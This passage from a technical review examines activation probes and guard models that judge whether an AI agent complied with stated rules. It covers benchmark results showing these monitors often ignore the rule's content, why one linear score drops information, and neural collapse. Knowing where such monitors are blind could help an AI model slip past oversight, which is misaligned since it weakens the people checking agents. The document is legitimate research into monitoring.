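| Limits of $1,000 (retail) and $5,000 (institutional) | violating | compliant |
| Limits of $5,000 (retail) and $1,000 (institutional) | compliant | violating |

Each rule and each scenario appears once with each verdict, so neither alone predicts the verdict. A bag-of-words model scores exactly 0.500 whether it is given the rule, the scenario or both.

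The verdicts form an exclusive-or. Suppose a representation simply adds a vector for the rule, r₁ or r₂, to a vector for the scenario, s₁ or s₂. The two compliant cases then add up to

(r₁ + s₂) + (r₂ + s₁),

and the two violating cases add up to

(r₁ + s₁) + (r₂ + s₂).

These sums are equal. The difference between the class averages is therefore zero, and the Internal Compliance Score has no direction to find.

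Other linear probes can't solve the problem either, unless the activations contain something that depends on the rule and scenario together. Without it, a scenario that scores higher than the other under one rule also scores higher under the other rule, where the correct order is reversed. The same is true when the two rules are compared within each scenario. In each template, every pair of a violation and a compliant case shares either a rule or a scenario, so barring ties, a linear score ranks exactly two of the four pairs correctly, which gives an AUROC of 0.5 within the template.

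### Results on the crossed benchmark

The last column shows the share of templates in which a detector got all four verdicts right. Independent coin tosses would achieve this in 6.25% of templates.

| Detector | AUROC | All four right |
|---|---|---|
| Original direction, three models | 0.50–0.54 | 0–3.5% |
| Refitted linear probe, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.507 | 0% |
| Refitted linear probe, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.616 | 7.0% |
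| Refitted neural network, Qwen3-8B | 0.670 | 11.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge, one-token verdict | 0.507 | 0% |
| Same judge, step-by-step reasoning | 0.849 | 74.4% |

The zeros are informative because a detector that guessed each verdict independently would get all four right in about 12 of the 200 templates. A linear probe on a purely additive representation would never get all four right, and neither would a detector that gave all four cases the same verdict.

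The refitted linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B got all four right in 14 templates. That success rate is no better than chance, but a linear probe can't get all four right in any template unless the activations combine rule and scenario. Together with the AUROC of 0.616, this suggests that the 8B model's activations contain a weak linear trace of the combination. The 1B model showed no sign of one, and a small neural network did no better on that model (0.501).

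The judge's results show that the task is solvable, though Sadhu and colleagues ran the step-by-step version on only 40 templates and with more computation per case. To judge the bank example, a model must identify the type of account, find the limit for that type and compare it with the balance. Llama-3.1-8B could usually do this in writing but not in a single pass. A model with a low score may therefore still have used the rule, since it may have found the right limit and failed at the comparison.

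By the earlier last-layer argument, a linear boundary as accurate as the judge's answers exists just before the judge writes its verdict, even if none exists before it starts reasoning.

### Latent Policy Guard

A guard model that takes the rules as input should have an advantage here. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) presents one called Latent Policy Guard, built on a 4-billion-parameter language model. It takes a numbered list of rules and a conversation. Before answering, it runs ten extra steps that produce vectors instead of words, four about the user's intent and six about the rules. It then outputs "safe", or "unsafe" with the numbers of the broken rules.

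Li and colleagues designed Latent Policy Guard to avoid the faults they had found in other guards. When they removed only the broken rule from the list, the right verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B switched to "safe" in 64% of cases, or 82% with written reasoning, while the specialised guard DynaGuard-8B switched in only 36%. Li and colleagues therefore trained Latent Policy Guard on about 40,000 examples with freshly drawn and shuffled lists, so that lists almost never repeated.

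It was 96.9% accurate on GuardSet-X, where one rule decides each case. On a version of DynaBench with shuffled lists and some broken rules removed, it scored 72.2%, just ahead of DynaGuard-8B at 71.8%. Li and colleagues take these results as evidence that its verdicts depend on the specific rules supplied.

The crossed benchmark points the other way. There, Latent Policy Guard had an AUROC of 0.535 and got all four verdicts right in 1% of templates. Sadhu and colleagues also gave it 200 violating cases from the benchmark, each with the broken rule and four irrelevant ones. It flagged 182. They then altered the list for those 182 cases:

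| Change to the list | Verdict switched to safe |
|---|---|
| Broken rule removed | 44.5% |
| Broken rule replaced by the version that permits the conduct | 7.1% |
| More irrelevant rules added | 2.7% |

Either of the first two changes should have switched every verdict. Yet the model gave the right rule's number 91–95% of the time. A plausible explanation is that it checks for a rule on the same subject as the conversation and flags the case if it finds one. The permissive version is on the same subject, so the model would still flag the case. Removing a rule, as Li and colleagues did on DynaBench, is an easier test because it also removes the subject.

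### The October 2026 audit

Two months after the first audit, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdict Without the Rule*, asked models directly for verdicts on OmniCompliance cases and measured how often altering the rule changed the verdict. They deleted the rule, replaced it with one from another domain, or negated its obligations by turning "must" into "must not". The first three columns of figures show the share of verdicts that changed.

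| Model | Rule deleted | Rule replaced | Rule negated | Accuracy with rule | Accuracy without rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.1% | 9.5% | 8.4% | 90.9% | 87.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 7.9% | 6.0% | 91.9% | 91.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.2% | 11.8% | 13.5% | 90.3% | 90.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.6% | 10.3% | 6.5% | 90.3% | 91.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1.4% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 51.1% | 50.0% |

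Nobody labelled the altered cases, so we don't know how many verdicts should have changed, but we can make a rough guess for replaced rules. About half the cases were violations, and conduct that breaks a health-privacy rule usually doesn't break a rule about cryptocurrency. A model that judged strictly by the rule it was given would therefore change its verdict on roughly half the cases, far more than the 8–12% for the four general-purpose models.

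Llama Guard 3 classified about 98% of cases as compliant regardless of the rule, probably because its makers trained it on a fixed list of harms.

The prompt included only the first 300 characters of each rule. If the decisive clause came later, the model never received it, so deleting the rule would have little effect.

#### Movement along the direction

The audit also measured how far changing the rule moved activations along the Internal Compliance Score direction. The average shift was 12.8% of the average size of the score on Llama-3.1-8B, 16.7% on Qwen2.5-7B, 21.0% on Llama-3.3-70B and 22.9% on Mistral-7B. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that the rule affects this direction only weakly.

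These percentages are hard to interpret because the score has no natural zero. On Llama-3.1-8B, its average size was 4.56 and the average shift was 0.58. If compliant cases typically scored 5 and violating ones 4, a shift of 0.58 would carry many cases across the midpoint, but if they scored 5 and −4, it would carry very few. Comparing the shift with the gap between the two classes would be more informative than comparing it with the score's size. The shifts also include movement in either direction, so a large one needn't be towards the right verdict.

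#### Cases where the rule was needed

Perhaps verdicts rarely changed because most scenarios make the answer obvious. To check, Sadhu and colleagues selected the cases that a model got right with the rule and wrong without it. There were between 94 and 187 such cases for each general-purpose model. Replacing the rule changed 73–78% of the verdicts in these cases.

Sadhu and colleagues read this as a sign that models follow the rule closely when it matters. But much of the effect comes from how the cases were selected. Their verdicts had already changed when the rule was removed, so they should often change again when a useless rule replaces it. Even with the altered verdicts shuffled at random, the researchers expected changes in 67–72% of the selected cases, and only Llama-3.1-8B clearly exceeded the figure expected for it. Negating the rule changed only 33–52% of verdicts in this group.

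Other datasets give better evidence that models can use a rule. In ContractNLI, the "rule" is a statement to check against a contract excerpt. Altering the statement changed 31.8% of Llama-3.3-70B's verdicts, almost four times the rate on OmniCompliance, and the model was 78.6% accurate on ContractNLI. On two LegalBench tasks, altering the rule changed 25.5% of verdicts, but the model was 49.7% accurate, so some of those changes may have been guesses.

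Two attempts to make the models rely more on the rule produced no significant gain in accuracy on the cases where altering the rule had changed nothing. The first put the full rule in the prompt and asked the models to quote the relevant clause before answering, which lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 2.8 points. The second added the direction to the activations of two Llama models. Both were already about 92% accurate on those cases, so there was little room to improve.

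### The case for the defence

The strongest results against a rule-dependent direction come from tests of particular directions in fairly small models. The largest model probed on the crossed benchmark had 8 billion parameters, and the refitted linear probe improved from 0.507 to 0.616 as model size increased from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. The October audit included a 70B model, but none of its models is close to the current frontier. Larger models might make the comparison in one pass, in which case their activations would contain more for a probe to detect.

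Information about the rule may also lie in a different direction from the one that detects violations in general. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, found something similar for harmful requests. Across five models with up to 32 billion parameters, directions fitted to ordinary harmful and harmless requests separated such requests with AUROCs of 0.996–0.999. On 70 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, each pair about a single topic, the AUROCs fell to 0.701–0.860, and the original thresholds blocked 69–99% of the harmless requests. But probes trained on such pairs reached AUROCs of 0.980–0.995 in the three models where this was tested.

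This only partly supports the defence. A bag-of-words model trained on the same pairs reached 0.955, so the wording of the requests accounted for most of the recovery. On the crossed benchmark, where wording can't help, retraining recovered much less.

Layer and token position matter as well. The refitted probes on the 1B model used the layer that worked best for detecting violations on OmniCompliance, which may be the wrong layer for combining a rule with a scenario. In the if-then-else experiments, whether a condition held was readable in a band of middle layers, and the answer appeared only in later ones. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) likewise found, using linear probes, that intermediate layers encoded the rule a model had inferred from examples. When some examples were wrong, the activations also encoded the competing rule.

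The Internal Compliance Score uses only the text's last token, which is normally part of the scenario. When Sadhu and colleagues moved the rule to the end, the score's AUROC on OmniCompliance fell to 0.668. A probe on the rule's tokens, or on a later token where the model has to give a verdict, might pick up information that the score misses.

Models can linearly represent which stated obligation applies to which party. *Legible Failures* (2026) gave models a text that assigned different obligations to several entities, then asked about one of them. When a model answered wrongly, a linear probe could often still recover the right obligation. The probe beat the baseline on 15 of 16 models, with the obligations and their order held fixed and only the entity in the question changing. This resembles the first step of the bank problem, finding the limit for an institutional account. Reaching a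 verdict also requires comparing that limit with the balance.

Training can also improve accuracy. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?*, fine-tuned a 4B model that turns the rule and the facts into one vector and each possible action into another, then picks the action whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the first. The choice between any two given actions therefore depends on a linear function of the first vector. They trained the model on pairs of situations that differ in one fact, such as whether a request came before or after a deadline. The share of new pairs for which it got both answers right rose from 30% to 98.7%.

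The training brought no convincing gain on real rules written by people. The synthetic pairs also changed the facts but kept the rule the same, so the model may have learned how certain templates work without depending on the rule's text.

Two tests changed the rule itself. *Jev-Guard* (2026) describes a guard with two outputs, one that chooses between "compliant" and "violating" and one that rates safety. The paper edited five kinds of rule without retraining the guard. The edits should have changed the verdict in 30 cases, six for each kind of rule. The compliance output was right both before and after the edit in 21 of these cases, but it missed all six in which a retention limit fell from 90 days to 30. The safety output got all 30 right, but it also marked six lawful 14-day retentions as unsafe. A guard can evidently respond to some edits, though a sample this small gives only a rough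 idea of how many.

In one example from *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini correctly changed its verdict when a strict policy became lenient. In another, Claude Haiku changed its verdict when "must not" became "is prohibited from", which means the same thing. A test of whether a detector responds to a rule's meaning should therefore include rewordings that preserve that meaning. Otherwise, a detector that reacts to any change in the text could pass.

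### The experiment that would decide

Rajput and colleagues say the main control their work still needs is to keep the facts and possible answers fixed, change only the rule so that the right answer changes, and compare the results with those for deleted and shuffled rules. The crossed benchmark provides cases of this kind. Settling the question for linear boundaries with this benchmark would require a more capable model, more data and a wider search for the direction.

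The model should be able to give most of the verdicts correctly in one token. If it can't, a failed probe may mean only that the problem was too hard to solve in one pass. The 200 templates are also too few for a probe on thousands of coordinates. Cover's count shows that a hyperplane can almost always separate 800 cases in 4,096 dimensions, whatever their labels. Several thousand templates would be better, and they should be easy to produce because a program assigns the verdicts.

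At every layer, researchers would then fit linear probes on the tokens of the rule, at the end of the scenario, and after a question about compliance. They would test the probes on kinds of rule not used in training, including reworded versions. If the model answers correctly, a last-layer probe after the question is almost guaranteed to succeed. Results from the end of the scenario, before anyone has asked for a verdict, are more informative because a low-compute monitor would normally read activations there.

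A high score there would show that the verdict is available, and an intervention could test whether the model uses it. Researchers could copy the component along the probe's direction from a run with one rule into a run with the other, then ask the model for the verdict. If this flipped the answer for new rules, and copying the component along a random direction did not, the model would have a verdict direction that depends on the rule. If the model answered correctly but every probe applied before the question scored near 0.5, a monitor would have to prompt the model for the verdict, or let it reason first, before a hyperplane could separate compliance from violation.

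## What is lost when compliance becomes one linear score

Even a hyperplane that perfectly separates compliance from violation reduces each case to one number, which a threshold then turns into a verdict. If the verdict on the shop's agent is "violating", the manager still doesn't know which rule the agent broke, how many it broke, when, how serious the violation was, or which exception was at issue. The score can preserve some of this information, depending on its weights and how they were trained.

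### How much a verdict leaves out

Suppose an agent breaks each of ten rules in 5% of cases, independently of the others. A yes-or-no fact with probability p carries −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits of information, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. Recording whether the agent broke a rule therefore gives 0.286 bits for one rule and 2.86 bits for all ten. A case complies with every rule with probability 0.95¹⁰ = 0.599, so a single verdict on whether it complies with all ten carries 0.97 bits. The verdict omits the other 1.89 bits, about two-thirds of the information in the full record.

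Only violating cases lose information, because a compliant case has only one possible record. A violating case loses 4.7 bits on average, the same uncertainty as a choice among 26 equally likely records. The share of information lost depends on how common violations are. If the agent broke each rule in only 0.1% of cases, the verdict would leave out 29% of the information, but a violating case would still lose 3.4 bits.

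A score can show more than whether the agent complied. A count of violations carries 1.33 bits, a little under half of the information in the record. If breaking the ten rules adds 1, 2, 4, and so on up to 512 points, the total identifies exactly which rules the agent broke, and a threshold of 1/2 still separates compliance from violation. But these weights put the nearest cases only 0.0008 from the hyperplane, compared with 0.16 for equal weights. An error of 0.001 in the indicator with the largest weight can then change the verdict.

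Nothing computed from the score can restore what it lacks. This follows from the data-processing inequality. Let X be the full record, S the score, and Z any result computed from S without another look at the case. If I(X; S) is the number of bits that S provides about X, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; S).

The reason is that Z adds no information about X once S is known, so the two together provide exactly I(X; S), and Z alone can't provide more than that. A language model that receives only the verdict "violating" can therefore only guess at the explanation. In the ten-rule example, whichever rule the model named, the agent would have broken it in only 12% of violating cases.

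### When it happened and which exception applied

A single score for a conversation also doesn't show when the violation happened. A probe that averages over tokens can give the same result for a disclosure in the first reply and one in the last. The operator can easily avoid this loss by saving the value the probe computes at each token. According to Rozenfeld and colleagues, GAVEL shows which rule fired and which tokens triggered it, even though its presence vector doesn't record order.

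The weights determine whether the score preserves exceptions. The earlier score for late refunds gave 2 points for lateness, −1 if the goods were faulty and +1 if the customer caused the fault. A late refund on sound goods and a late refund on goods the customer broke both score 2, although the shop would explain the two violations differently. Weights of 4, −3 and 2 with a threshold of 2.5 give the same verdicts but distinguish these cases, which score 4 and 3. Training on verdicts alone doesn't reward the second set of weights for this distinction.

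### Distance is not severity

Violations of very different severity can lie the same distance from the hyperplane. In the refund rule's score, b − a + 0.5, the condition a is 1 for any refund above $100, so unapproved refunds of $101 and $50,000 both score −0.5 and both lie 0.35 from the hyperplane.

Counting violations can put a less serious case farther from the boundary than a more serious one. Suppose the agent refunds $101 without approval and also tells an unverified customer the date of their last order. This breaks both rules, so the case is 1.06 from the boundary. The unapproved $50,000 refund breaks only one rule, so it is 0.35 away.

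A transcript's distance from a trained probe's boundary usually reflects the probe's confidence more than the severity of the violation. A transcript with an explicit statement that nobody approved a $101 refund may be further from the boundary than one with only a hint that nobody approved a $50,000 refund.

Chen and colleagues say it is unclear how existing safety methods quantify the severity of a request or identify what makes it unsafe. The specialised faces of their Safety Polytope help somewhat to identify what makes a request unsafe, but their analysis doesn't establish that a text further outside a face is more harmful. A shop that cares about severity could train a second score on severity ratings, or look up the refund amount.

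### Neural collapse

Fitting a probe to a frozen model doesn't change the activations, so another probe can still look for the details missing from the score. Fine-tuning the model itself to give verdicts is riskier because it can remove those details from the activations. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) describes the extreme form, called neural collapse.

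"Prevalence of Neural Collapse During the Terminal Phase of Deep Learning Training" trained 480 image classifiers on seven datasets and continued after the training error had fallen to almost zero. The loss was still positive, because it keeps falling as correct predictions become more confident. During this further training, the last-layer activations of each class converged on the class average. With C classes, the cosine between any two class averages, measured from the overall average, approached −1/(C − 1), which is the widest equal separation possible.

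With two classes that cosine is −1, so all compliant cases would end up at one point and all violating cases at the opposite point. An unapproved refund and an unverified disclosure would have the same activation, so by the data-processing inequality, no probe on that layer could distinguish them.

In practice, some of the detail often survives. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of a standard image dataset into five, such as "airplane or dog", and trained a network on the merged labels. The activations collapsed into five clusters by the usual measure, but each cluster still contained two smaller ones, even after 1,000 passes through the data. They found these smaller clusters automatically and used them as labels for a linear probe, which recognised the original ten classes with more than 93% accuracy on new images.

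This didn't work for every network, and similar classes were harder to recover. When Yang and colleagues trained on natural groupings, bicycles and motorcycles stayed mixed but separate from buses and trains. If the same holds for compliance, a network trained on verdicts might still distinguish a refund violation from a disclosure violation but confuse two kinds of disclosure violation.

Collapse is also weaker on new data and on hard tasks. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that collapse does not appear on test images. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) notes that in the original experiments, the ratio of within-class to between-class variation ranged from about 0.0001 on handwritten digits to more than 1 on the hardest image task.

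### Does it happen in language models?

Ordinary language-model training lacks the conditions that usually produce collapse. In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) treat each possible next token as a class. There are far more tokens than dimensions, some tokens are much more common than others, and the same text can continue in several ways. Training normally stops long before the error reaches zero. Wu and Papyan trained 230 small models on children's stories and found that larger models with more training came closer to collapse but did not reach it.

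The clearest evidence on larger models comes from Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*. In 13 of 14 models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, 79–91% of the variance in activations was among contexts with the same next token. (The exception, GPT-2 XL, had 69%.) Abrahao argues that this variation is stored information about the context and that more training wouldn't remove it. For a choice between two tokens, Abrahao proves that

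D ≥ 16q(1 − q)I / R²,

where D is the average squared distance of the activations from their mean, q is the average probability of the first token, I is the information that the context provides about the choice, and R is the maximum length of the difference between the two tokens' vectors. If the context matters to the choice, the activations have to spread out.

This suggests that whether a compliance model must keep violations of different rules apart depends on its training task. It must if it has to name the broken rule, but not if it only has to output "violating", because I is then zero for the choice between rules and so is the bound.

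Training on a two-way verdict doesn't guarantee collapse. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to label online comments as toxic or not. They saw no strong evidence of collapse, even after more than three times the usual number of training steps. Retraining only the classifier's last layer on data with a better balance of groups improved accuracy on the group of comments it classified least accurately, so the frozen activations still contained information that the old boundary had used poorly.

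### Effects on transfer

A milder loss of information can still hurt performance on other tasks. *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* (2020) describes how fine-tuning can narrow a model's representations to what the immediate task needs. In *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022), Razdaibiedina, Khetan and colleagues reduced this effect in BERT by penalizing the model when a simple map couldn't reconstruct the original activations from the fine-tuned ones. Their method beat the alternatives on 10 of 13 language tasks.

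In image models, collapse has benefits as well as drawbacks. In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) compared the layers of one network. Layers with stronger collapse were better at detecting unfamiliar inputs (correlation 0.77) but less useful for new classification tasks (−0.60). The researchers therefore trained the main network to keep its activations varied and added a separate component in which they encouraged collapse.

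A boundary can also be good without complete collapse. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) links success with few labelled examples to low variation along the directions that matter for the decision. Violations could vary little along the verdict direction and still differ in other directions according to which rule the agent broke.

### The cost of changing a rule

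Changing one rule can require new weights on conditions that the change didn't mention. "If a then b" works with weights of −1 on a and +1 on b. If the shop extends the rule to "if a or c, then b", equal and opposite weights on a and b no longer work. The case where all three conditions hold would get the same score as the case where only c holds, but the first complies and the second doesn't. Approval (b) now needs a larger weight than before. An extra rule can also make a linear boundary impossible, as the disclosure rule did for the shop.

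Changing the rules can also make old training labels wrong. Suppose the shop has 10,000 cases labelled under the ten rules above and repeals one rule. About 4,010 cases are labelled "violating", and in about 315 of them the agent broke only the repealed rule. Those 315 now comply, but the labels don't show which ones they are, so someone has to recheck all 4,010. If the shop adds a rule instead, it has to check the 5,990 compliant cases against it.

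With separate violation indicators, repealing a rule means deleting one term from the sum. If the refund limit rises from $100 to $200 and the amount is in the shop's records, only one number in the code changes. A rule about something new needs a new detector with its own training examples, but the other detectors stay the same. However, errors from several detectors can add up.

A model that reads the policy avoids most of the relabelling. OpenAI says in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* that developers can revise a policy easily because the model reads it with each case, whereas a traditional classifier has to infer its boundary from many labelled examples. Reasoning from the policy takes more computing power and time, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*. Some models that read the rules also don't adjust their judgments when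 the rules change, so a shop would still have to test each revision.

### A score for triage

The best defence of a single score is that it is needed only to select conversations for closer review. The data-processing inequality applies to results computed from the score alone, so it doesn't limit a reviewer who opens the transcript. In the ten-rule example, an accurate verdict lets reviewers skip the 60% of cases that comply, and the information it leaves out concerns only the remaining cases, which they will read anyway.

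Keeping the evidence takes little storage if the shop saves text. For a conversation of 2,000 tokens, the transcript takes about 8 kilobytes, while one layer of activations with 4,096 coordinates takes about 16 megabytes at 16-bit precision. Running the same model on the transcript again reproduces the activations almost exactly. A more expensive model could also read the flagged transcripts first and suggest which rule the agent broke.

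Triage works less well when reviewers can't read everything the score flags. If they start with the highest scores, they may spend the day on obvious $101 refunds and never reach the ambiguous $50,000 one. The shop could sort flagged cases by refund amount instead. Reviewers also never see violations that score below the threshold unless they read a random sample of unflagged conversations. A threshold borrowed from another setting may be badly wrong.

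The defence doesn't apply to a system that has to act during the conversation. If the score blocks the agent's next step, it doesn't indicate whether the agent should ask a manager for approval or check the customer's identity. The system has to check the conditions separately to find which ones are unmet.
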